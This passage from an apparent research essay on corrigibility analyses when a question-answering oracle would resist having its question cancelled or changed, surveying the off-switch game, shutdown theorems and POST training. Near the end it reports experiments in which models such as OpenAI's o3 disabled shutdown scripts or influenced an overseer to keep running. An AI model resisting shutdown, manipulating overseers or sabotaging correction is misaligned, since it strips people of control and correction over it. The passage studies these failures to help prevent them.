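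Neither kind of indifference gives an oracle a reason to ask what its question means. Suppose the harbour oracle notices that "ships" might not include ferries, and that asking the authority would lower its score by 0.01. With Armstrong's compensatory reward, it expects 0.8 if it stays silent and 0.79 if it asks, whatever the authority replies. A causally indifferent oracle won't ask either, because its plan assumes that asking can't make a clarification more likely. An indifferent oracle stays silent because a correction is worth nothing to it, but the authority receives the same unhelpful forecast as it would if an oracle defending a fixed question stayed silent to avoid a correction.

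In their work on shutdown instructions, Carey and Everitt call a person *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, on the available information, it would be better than letting the system continue. They prove that utility indifference and causal indifference lead to appropriate shutdown under certain conditions, one of which is that the system leaves its user vigilant. Indifference doesn't guarantee this, since the user may never learn what is wrong. To be vigilant, the harbour authority would have to notice that the forecast included ferries while it could still correct the question.

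Designers could deal with some of this outside the objective, for example by making ordinary program code list the possible readings of every question before the oracle starts work. Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that lets the system pursue its task only in ways that keep the user vigilant, ensure that it obeys a shutdown request, and allow it to be shut down without harm. They prove that the algorithm works whenever some course of action meets all three requirements. But to check vigilance and harm, the system needs to know what the user really values, and they point out that a system with that knowledge would need instructions much less.

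## Objectives that treat a reworded question as evidence of what the asker wants

An oracle with an intended-question objective aims to tell the authority what the authority wants to know. If the oracle isn't sure what that is, a reworded question helps it find out, so it can gain a good deal from a correction. An indifferent oracle accepts a correction but gains nothing from it, so it won't ask what its question means.

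In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building AI systems in general on this principle. A machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, it would start out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour would be its ultimate source of information about them. In Bostrom's terms, the final goal of such a machine never changes, and a correction changes only its beliefs about that goal.

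### A score that only the human can see

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had already formalized the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their model is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. For example, it might learn that a person wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

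Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has reason to teach the robot what she values, and the robot has reason to learn it. In one example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so if she were working alone, she would do best to make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this might infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own two items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The harbour authority could teach its oracle in a similar way, by mentioning that the forecast is for a freight quay.

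### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same approach to correction. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this case

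E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the robot's expectation. The left side is the value of waiting. The right side is the value of acting or switching off without consulting the human, whichever is better. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is worth 30 on average if she does.

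The result holds only if the human's decision is related to U. If the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. An oracle built on this model can therefore treat a correction from the authority differently from a typing error or an intruder's message. Neither an oracle defending a fixed question nor an indifferent oracle would make this distinction.

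### What a clarification is worth

In the harbour example, the oracle chooses between two answers instead of between acting and stopping. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the authority having meant all ships and 0.3 to it having meant cargo ships only. It expects to score 0.8 on the first question and 0.75 on the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an answer to the wrong question scores 0.3 either way. If the oracle answers at once, it does best by forecasting the total, and its expected score is

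0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

If it waits for the authority to clarify the question, it can give the right forecast in both cases:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785

The clarification is worth 0.135. If the oracle tried to prevent it, with the usual even chance of success and penalty of 0.05, it would expect only 0.6675. If asking about the ambiguity carried a penalty of 0.01, the oracle would still expect 0.775 from asking, so it would ask, whereas the indifferent oracle stayed silent under the same penalty.

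With a quadratic score, the oracle could also hedge. It expects about 700 fewer cargo ships than ships of all kinds, so without a clarification its best answer is about 210 below its forecast of the total. Hedging raises its expected score to about 0.68 and reduces the value of a clarification to about 0.105. But the authority might not notice that the hedged number answers neither question.

The off-switch game is about stopping an AI, and it applies to cancelling a question only if the oracle's objective includes the answer's value to the authority. If nobody is going to build the quay and the forecast would take up staff time, the authority is better off without the forecast, and the cancellation is evidence of this. An objective that measures only accuracy on the intended question leaves out whether the authority benefits from an answer, so its designers still have to decide how to score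 a question that nobody wants answered.

### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues call an agent a *direct learner* if it tries to maximize the reward function the user intends and treats whatever the user provides as data about that function. They argue in Claim 4 that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for this data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

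The assumptions are those of Claim 2, adapted to an oracle. The main difference is that the score must depend on the intended question, not on the words the authority uses.

In the rocks and diamonds world, an optimal direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, unlike the agent that protects its reward function. The direct learner then gathers diamonds.

### What the asker meant and what the asker wants now

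An intended-question objective can refer to what the asker meant when asking or to what the asker wants when the oracle answers. These are the same if the asker only clarifies the question, but they differ if the asker changes their mind.

The first case is an oracle whose objective is to answer the question the authority meant in January. A clarification in March is evidence of that meaning, so the oracle has reason to welcome it. But a replacement question would use the same words, so the oracle has to infer whether the authority is clarifying its question or changing it. For example, an authority that meant cargo ships from the start might have an 80% chance of restating its question by March, while one that meant all ships might have a 10% chance of switching to cargo ships for some new reason. If the oracle initially put the probability that the authority meant cargo ships at 30%, the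 new wording raises it to about 77%, and the oracle forecasts cargo ships. If it was instead 99% sure that the authority meant all ships, it remains about 93% sure after the same message, so it treats the message as a change of mind and keeps forecasting the total for all ships.

An oracle that can ignore a change of mind has no need to prevent it. But if the authority will retrain it to follow the new question, an oracle that is certain the authority meant all ships has the same reason to resist as one with a fixed-question objective. The formal models mostly describe oracles of this kind, since θ stays the same throughout Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, and Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task.

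An oracle whose objective tracks what the authority currently wants accepts both clarifications and replacements. But it can also gain by changing what the authority wants, for the same reason that an oracle with a current-question objective gains from an easier question. Changing the authority's interests is probably harder than changing its words, but if the oracle succeeded, the authority would sincerely say that it had got what it wanted. Neth notes a similar gap in the hotel example, where the argument for asking assumes that the assistant's proposal doesn't change Alice's preferences.

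### Learning that the oracle cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while acting on it. It calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control, so that learning means finding out those facts. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which objective it will learn.

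Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and Black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now plays to lose because losing is easier than winning.

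Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker is easier and has a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor has a reward of 1, and the parent's answer determines which reward counts. They trained simple agents on a grid where the agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 for each move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent's objective weighted the two careers equally until it asked. It learned to collect the money without asking, which scored 4.9 by its own mixed objective and −0.1 by the correct one. In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, although going straight to the money would have scored higher under either career's reward.

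If a clarification decides which question is right, an oracle that expects a harder question has reason to avoid hearing it. Avoiding it doesn't help if the clarification only provides evidence about the right question, because the authority meant cargo ships whether or not it ever says so. The oracle can no longer change what the authority meant in January, so learning about it can be uninfluenceable. But what the oracle tells the authority in the meantime can partly determine what the authority will want in June.

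### The question the authority would have asked

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to take people's later wishes into account without letting the agent influence those wishes. Suppose people tell an agent to pursue whatever objective someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the objective itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the objective that someone *would have* written had they never switched the agent on, writing its own note achieves nothing.

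Everitt and colleagues analyse a general version, in which the agent pursues the reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. Under the same three assumptions as Claim 2, their Claim 5 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

Suppose the harbour oracle's safe policy is to send no messages before it answers in June. If the authority wins a freight contract in April and changes its question to one about cargo ships, the oracle follows the change, because the authority would have made it even if the oracle had stayed silent. If the oracle talks the authority into asking whether any ship will call, the oracle gains nothing, because the authority would not have asked that question otherwise.

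The same rule can make the oracle disregard a real correction. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore an update the user would not have made under the safe policy. If the authority notices the ferries only because the oracle mentions them in a progress report, the oracle disregards the clarification that follows. The designers could choose a safe policy that includes one neutral question about what "ships" means, but they would have to anticipate which questions the oracle would need to ask.

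| The oracle aims to answer | Clarification | Change of mind for outside reasons | Change of mind that the oracle causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority meant when it asked | Welcomes it | Ignores it, or resists if retraining would enforce it | Has no reason to cause one |
| What the authority wants when the oracle answers | Welcomes it | Accepts it | May try to cause one |
| What the authority would have asked under the safe policy | Follows it if it would have come anyway | Follows it | Has no reason to cause one |

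The third option handles changes of mind best, but it requires the oracle to predict a conversation that never takes place. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and whose answer to use.

### An oracle that is already sure

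The value of a clarification falls as the oracle becomes more confident. If q is the probability that the authority meant all ships, and the oracle would otherwise forecast the total, a clarification is worth 0.45 × (1 − q). This is 0.135 when q is 0.7 and 0.0045 when q is 0.99. At 99% confidence, the oracle would no longer ask if asking carried a penalty of 0.01.

Confidence also matters if the authority can make mistakes. Suppose the oracle must follow whatever clarification it receives. At 70% confidence, it does better by waiting for one unless the chance of a mistaken clarification exceeds about 28%. At 99% confidence, the limit is only 0.9%. Neth finds a similar limit in the hotel example. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, it does better by booking without asking once the chance of a misleading reply exceeds about 1.2%.

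In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Neth distinguishes hearing a signal from deferring to it. An assistant that could listen to Alice and then decide for itself would lose nothing by listening. A confident oracle may therefore let the authority clarify the question and then ignore the clarification. It has reason to prevent the clarification only if it will have to follow it.

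The authority should sometimes want its oracle to treat a reworded question as evidence rather than as an order. If a clerk sends the harbour oracle a correction meant for another department, the authority gets a better forecast when the oracle ignores it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that correctly infers a person's preferences from their orders serves that person at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

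This defence works only if the oracle's confidence is justified. If designers made the oracle as uncertain as possible, it would ask about every word or give poor answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but eventually makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options. They recommend representing uncertainty accurately.

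They also acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn about the objective from them, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on both how the agent gets its information and how well its confidence matches the facts. Similarly, an oracle that could read the authority's planning documents might prefer them to a clerk's binding instruction.

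### An oracle with the wrong model of its asker

Uncertainty doesn't help if the oracle misunderstands the evidence. Carey (2017) shows this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a system that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. One of its actions leads to a loss of 50 in half of all cases and is worth 2 in the other half. A system with the error counts the loss as a gain of 54. It therefore prefers this action to a safe alternative worth 1 whatever it believes about the human's preferences, so an instruction to shut down gives it no reason to stop. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases outweighs anything the human can gain in the rest.

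An oracle could make a less dramatic mistake of the same kind if its designers allowed for only two readings of the harbour question, all ships and ships on scheduled services. When the authority says that it meant cargo ships, the oracle can only treat this as a careless description of one of those two readings. Repeating the correction wouldn't help, because the oracle gives the right reading a probability of zero.

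Errors are likely because the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models assume, as Skalse and Abate (2022) observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a direct learner can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward function, so the designer has to specify the relationship. Their counterfactual method avoids this difficulty because an agent can learn from experience how people set objectives.

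Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. In their simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the human obeyed too little, while robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well. This suggests it is better to give an oracle too many possible readings than too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often its own model would have chosen the same action. If the model's choices differed from the orders too often, the robot kept obeying. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. An oracle could likewise follow the asker's words until its model had a good record of predicting clarifications. Carey replies that a system with safeguards against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others.

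### An oracle that asks too much

If a clarification is worth 0.135 to the oracle, it has reason to give up anything worth less to get one. It might query the authority repeatedly, withhold the forecast until someone replies, or search the staff's correspondence. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Claim 4 allows this because interrogation can make the data more informative. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule it out either, because an agent that can't steer what it learns can still speed up the learning by undesirable means.

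An objective that covered everything the authority cared about would penalize the oracle for the nuisance its queries cause. If the objective covered only accuracy on the intended question, its designers would have to restrict the queries in some other way. For instance, they could let the oracle ask one question before it starts work and give it no access to correspondence.

### Does an uncertain agent always want to learn?

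The argument for waiting resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational agent's decisions worse in expectation. Neth objects that the theorem rests on demanding assumptions, namely that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that any doubt about one's own updating makes it rational to refuse information in some situations.

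Neth responds to the objection that such failures may be rare by arguing that a single one could be irreversible and that people often send misleading signals about what they want. His argument undermines the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, though he accepts the broader idea of teaching AI systems what people want as they go along. For an oracle, these departures from ideal reasoning matter most when a clarification is worth little. A small error in updating could easily cancel a gain of 0.0045 but is unlikely to cancel one of 0.135.

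### Keeping a way to overrule the oracle

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns what its user intends but ignores possible changes to its learning process when it plans. The harbour oracle would then seek clarifications and have no reason to prevent the authority from changing how it interprets them. If it began to dismiss real corrections, the authority could switch it to answering the current question.

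Carey likewise argues for relying on one small, verified component that enforces shutdown, rather than on an entire model of human preferences being correct. In his game, a system with a hard-coded shutdown command gives the human an expected gain of 0.9, even though it may still contain the sign error. But this works only if the system can't avoid the point where the human gives the command. When Carey adds a route around that point, the faulty system takes it, much as an oracle might answer early to avoid having its question changed.

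## Objectives that leave cancellation unranked or make it the goal

An indifferent oracle still compares a cancelled question with an answered one, and its designers have to set up its score or its planning so that the comparison gives it no reason to interfere. Philosophers have proposed two ways to avoid having to do this. Designers could train a system to have no preference between stopping early and running on, or they could make shutdown its only final goal. Both proposals are about switching a system off, so they apply most directly to an oracle whose owners switch it off when they cancel its question.

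### Why a useful system tends to care about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest why this is difficult.

The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. He also assumes that its preferences are consistent, so that, for instance, its preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on which others are available. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers to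 keep running, and reliably cause it if it prefers to stop.

This matters because the second theorem suggests that useful agents usually have a preference one way or the other. It assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one, discover from zero to five facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent regards a short run with three facts as exactly equal to a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five to that short run. Each short run can therefore equal at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

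For the same reason, an oracle with a fixed score for cancelled questions would prefer that hard questions be cancelled and easy ones kept. Armstrong's compensatory reward avoids this by making the value of a cancellation depend on the reward the oracle would otherwise have expected, which breaks one of the consistency conditions.

By the third theorem, agents that have complete preferences and will accept less now to get more later will sometimes make sacrifices to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether shutdown comes before or after an idle day. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. Having to give something up therefore won't reliably deter an oracle that plans its research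 over many steps from interfering.

Designers could train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate one of the first theorem's assumptions. Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make misleading arguments or build a decoy button. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

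Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of asking. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to obey once told to drop it. Similarly, a request to shut down may persuade an agent that carrying on would have bad results, and an agent that respects people's wishes may object to tampering after such a request. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that it is difficult to build agents that accept shutdown when the alternative is a catastrophe, unless we also assume that the agents badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them.

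The objection is much weaker for an oracle scored only on accuracy. If the authority cancels the harbour question because it has run out of money, the cancellation is not evidence that the forecast would have been inaccurate, and the oracle's objective gives no weight to the authority's wishes. Thorstad's point applies to oracles that aim to give the authority what it wants.

### Having no preference about when to stop

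In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of a run. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four when both runs were the same length, but it would have no preference between runs of different lengths.

Having no preference between two runs is different from regarding them as equally good. If the agent regarded a short run and a long run as equally good, adding one fact to the long run would make the agent prefer it. Under POST, the agent still has no preference after the long run gains one fact, or even a hundred.

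Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. It considers how well an action would turn out for each length, and gives the action no credit for making one length more likely.

Suppose the harbour oracle's run ends on Monday if the authority cancels the question, and otherwise on Friday, when the oracle answers. Interfering carries the usual penalty of 0.05.

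| What the oracle does | Score if the run ends on Monday | Expected score if it ends on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the authority alone | 0 | 0.80 |
| Interferes | −0.05 | 0.75 |

Interfering is worse for both lengths, so an oracle with Neutrality+ doesn't interfere. An ordinary oracle also considers the probabilities. If the chance of cancellation is 90% and interfering would halve it, the ordinary oracle expects 0.39 from interfering and 0.08 from leaving the authority alone.

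The protection depends on the oracle having to give something up to interfere. If it could prevent a cancellation without giving anything up, both rows of the table would be the same, and it might interfere at random. It also wouldn't try to hide the interference, which would make it easier to catch.

An agent that satisfies POST could still create helpers that resist shutdown. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, which reports training experiments on POST, one respondent concedes this but argues that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. An oracle's helpers may be much simpler, though, like the searches that carry on with an old question.

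Thorstad criticizes POST for making agents less useful. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be better off not having paid their taxes. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise ignores the benefits of a longer run, however large they are.

An oracle could lose accuracy this way. Suppose that asking the authority for two more days would raise its expected score from 0.8 to 0.9. It still won't ask if the request lowers its score by 0.01 for each possible length. Thornley argues that agents with Neutrality+ can still be useful. For an oracle, the loss seems manageable because the authority can set a generous deadline itself.

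### Training systems to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward function intended to produce POST and tested it on simple agents. They treat an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The reward function therefore penalizes agents for repeatedly choosing the same run length.

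The agent repeats the same task many times. In its i-th run, collecting a coin worth c earns

λᵃ × c/m, where a = n − (i − 1)/L

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, L is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, which may offer more coins. For example, an agent might have two lengths available and choose the long one in its first two runs. If λ is 0.9, collecting the maximum in the third run earns 0.9 if that run is long and about 1.11 if it is short. Over many runs, the agent does best by choosing each length about half the time and collecting as many coins as it can in each run.

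In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues applied this method to neural networks. Their agents collected coins on a grid where stepping on a particular square delayed shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between shorter and longer runs, with a maximum score of 1, and usefulness by the fraction it collected of the coins available in a run of the chosen length. On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

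They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for a short run, and a good and a bad option for a long run. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%. After training, both gave the long runs close to 50% and almost never chose a bad option.

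Another 500 prompts tested whether the models would accept a lower score to avoid an early shutdown, a choice their training hadn't covered. One option reduced the chance of a short run but lowered the score for every run length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
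| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Both averages ended well below 0.5, so the training did more than make the models' choices random. But a fully neutral model would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23% to 30%. When influencing shutdown didn't affect the score, Qwen became close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown more generally, even when doing so improved its score for each run length. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

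These results show that the training can affect kinds of choices that it didn't include. But the models picked from lists that spelled out the scores and probabilities. An oracle in the middle of a research task would have to notice for itself that it could influence the authority.

### Does the solution carry over to changed questions?

Cancelling a question changes the length of the run only if it also ends the run. If the authority withdraws the harbour question on Monday but leaves the oracle on until Friday, the cancelled run is as long as the answered one. POST then allows the oracle to prefer the answered run, so the oracle may have reason to resist the withdrawal.

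Clarification and replacement usually have the same problem. If the authority switches the question to cargo ships, the oracle still runs until Friday. With a fixed-question objective, it expects 0.50 from interfering and 0.30 from accepting, just as it would without POST. The oracle needs preferences between runs of the same length to be useful, and here such a preference gives it a reason to resist changes to its question.

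POST could even make this kind of oracle harder to deter. If the authority threatened an ordinary oracle with cancellation unless it accepted the cargo question, that oracle would interfere only if its chance of success was above 43.75%. Suppose an oracle with Neutrality+ gives equal weight to a run that ends on Monday and one that ends on Friday, and that there is a small chance of cancellation even if it accepts. If it interferes and fails, its run ends on Monday. If it interferes and the run lasts until Friday, the interference must have worked, so for that ending it expects 0.75, compared with 0.30 from accepting. If the run ends on Monday, interfering leaves it only 0.05 worse off than accepting. Because it ignores how likely each ending is, it prefers to interfere even if it will almost certainly fail.

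A natural extension would be to train the oracle to have preferences only between outcomes with the same question. It would prefer a more accurate forecast of cargo ships to a less accurate one, but have no preference between forecasting cargo ships and the total. Having no question would count as a separate case.

| Change | Preferences only between runs of the same length | Preferences only between runs with the same question |
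|---|---|---|
| Cancellation that ends the run | No reason to pay to prevent it | No reason to pay to prevent it |
| Cancellation while the oracle stays on | May resist | No reason to pay to prevent it |
| Clarification or replacement | May resist | No reason to pay to prevent it |

The last column depends on the conjecture that Thornley's argument still works when questions replace run lengths. The work on POST proves and tests its results for run lengths, not for changed questions.

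Training the extended version could also be harder. Thornley has suggested that POST should be comparatively easy to instil because the length of a run is easy to observe, and so the right behaviour is easy to reward. Whether two questions are the same is harder to judge. Designers could go by the exact wording, but then the oracle would treat a question about "ships" and the same question about "vessels" as different. Like an indifferent oracle, it would also have no reason to ask what its question means.

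A simpler option is to turn every change of question into a shutdown. Carey and Everitt think solving the shutdown problem is probably the key to handling corrections in general, and note that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. The authority could stop the harbour oracle on Monday and give the cargo question to a fresh copy. The first copy would then only have to accept a shorter run, which is what POST is designed for.

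This works only if the first copy's score doesn't depend on anything that happens after it stops. Otherwise, that copy might prefer a run that ends on Monday with a note urging the fresh copy to forecast the total. The authority would also lose any research it didn't pass on, and the research it did pass on could contain such a note.

### An oracle that wants to stop

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. Designers would keep the system from shutting down until it had done some useful work, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe.

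They argue that this goal is safer than most for three reasons. Shutdown is easier to define than human welfare (it could mean computer use falling below some threshold, for instance), and designers can reward it directly in training. It also leaves the system nothing to do afterwards. A system that has to make a thousand paperclips might make a million and still use up resources checking that it had succeeded, but a system that has shut down can't check anything. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire, because a system that learns to hack will use this ability to open the safe and switch itself off.

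A harbour oracle of this kind would give its forecast only to get the authority to switch it off. If the authority cancelled the question and switched the oracle off, the oracle's goal would be met. But if the authority left the oracle running, the oracle would have lost its way of getting shut down and could have reason to resist the cancellation.

An oracle that wanted to stop as soon as possible might also resist a replacement question that took longer to answer. If it had two hours of work left on the total and monthly forecasts would take ten, it would have reason to argue against switching to them. It would welcome a clarification that shortened the work, whether or not the clarification expressed what the authority meant.

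A goal of having no pending question would be more dangerous than a goal of shutting down, because the oracle would still be running after a withdrawal and could try to stop anyone from asking it anything else.

### The danger that it provokes its own shutdown

The main objection, which Goldstein and Robinson take from Soares and colleagues, is that a system with this goal will manipulate people into switching it off. The manipulation might harm them, or they might have to switch the system off so often that it becomes useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this type as "suicidal", because the agent shuts down immediately if it can.

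Goldstein and Robinson reply that such manipulation shows that the designers have set up the system's surroundings badly, and that the failure is safe. If a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off, the designers can switch it off and change the next version so that misbehaviour is a less effective way to get shut down. One method is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the system's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design suitable surroundings, and they doubt that this would be easy to show.

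Their reply depends on people noticing the misbehaviour. People would easily notice disturbing pictures, but an oracle could also get its question withdrawn by giving vague progress reports or exaggerating the difficulty of the forecast. The authority might then conclude that the question was poor and never redesign anything.

Delaying shutdown after a cancellation can also bring back resistance. Suppose the harbour oracle needs four more hours to finish its forecast, after which the authority will switch it off. If a cancellation leads to immediate shutdown, the oracle can be switched off four hours sooner by provoking one. If the authority instead waits a day after a cancellation, answering leads to an earlier shutdown, so the oracle has reason to resist losing its question. Only a delay of four hours removes both incentives, and the right delay changes as the work progresses. The designers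 must then balance a cancellation against an answer, as they would with a compensatory reward.

Goldstein and Robinson also accept that a shutdown-seeking system may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They don't see this as a serious problem, since people could still switch the system off. For the harbour authority, this possible resistance would make changing the question safer than retraining the oracle to care about the answer.

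## What present models do when a task is stopped or changed

The evidence from present AI systems is indirect. Researchers have tested language models that follow instructions, not oracles with a known objective. They can't directly check whether such a model has something like a fixed-question objective, and its training may not have given it a single objective. Researchers also don't appear to have published any experiment that withdraws or rewords a pending question and measures whether the model tries to prevent the change. In the closest experiments, researchers tell a model to stop partway through a task or give it new information about the task while it works.

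In ordinary use, a model has little opportunity to resist because the server makes the change. When a user revises a request, today's servers abort the old request and submit a replacement, as Zhang, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Serving a Revisable World* (2026). Output from the old run may still take effect after the user has changed the request, so they propose a server that first revokes the old run's permission to publish anything. In most of the experiments below, the model instead receives a message and can follow it or carry on.

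### Three explanations for ignoring a change

Suppose the harbour authority tells a model to count only cargo ships, and the model still reports the total for all ships. The authority couldn't tell why from the wrong number alone. The model might be defending its original task, as the argument from goal-content integrity predicts. Its instructions might not make clear whether the new message overrides the old one. Or it might try to follow the correction and fail, for instance because its notes are full of figures for all ships.

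Researchers can tell these explanations apart by adding control conditions.

| Control condition | If the model defends its task | If its instructions are unclear | If it revises poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in advance that the change takes priority | May still resist | Accepts the change | Still gets the new task wrong |
| Make a change that leaves the best answer the same | Has no reason to resist | May still hesitate | May still lose track |
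| Let the model give something up to prevent the change | May do so | Has no reason to | Has no reason to |

Another useful control is to give the final version of the task to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy also fails, the task may be too hard. The first control is less decisive than it looks, because a model with some tendency to defend its task could still give more weight to an explicit instruction.

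### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down before it could finish. Some models modified or disabled the shutdown program and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of its first 100 runs.

Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction. When Palisade added that the models should allow shutdown even if they hadn't completed the task, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs.

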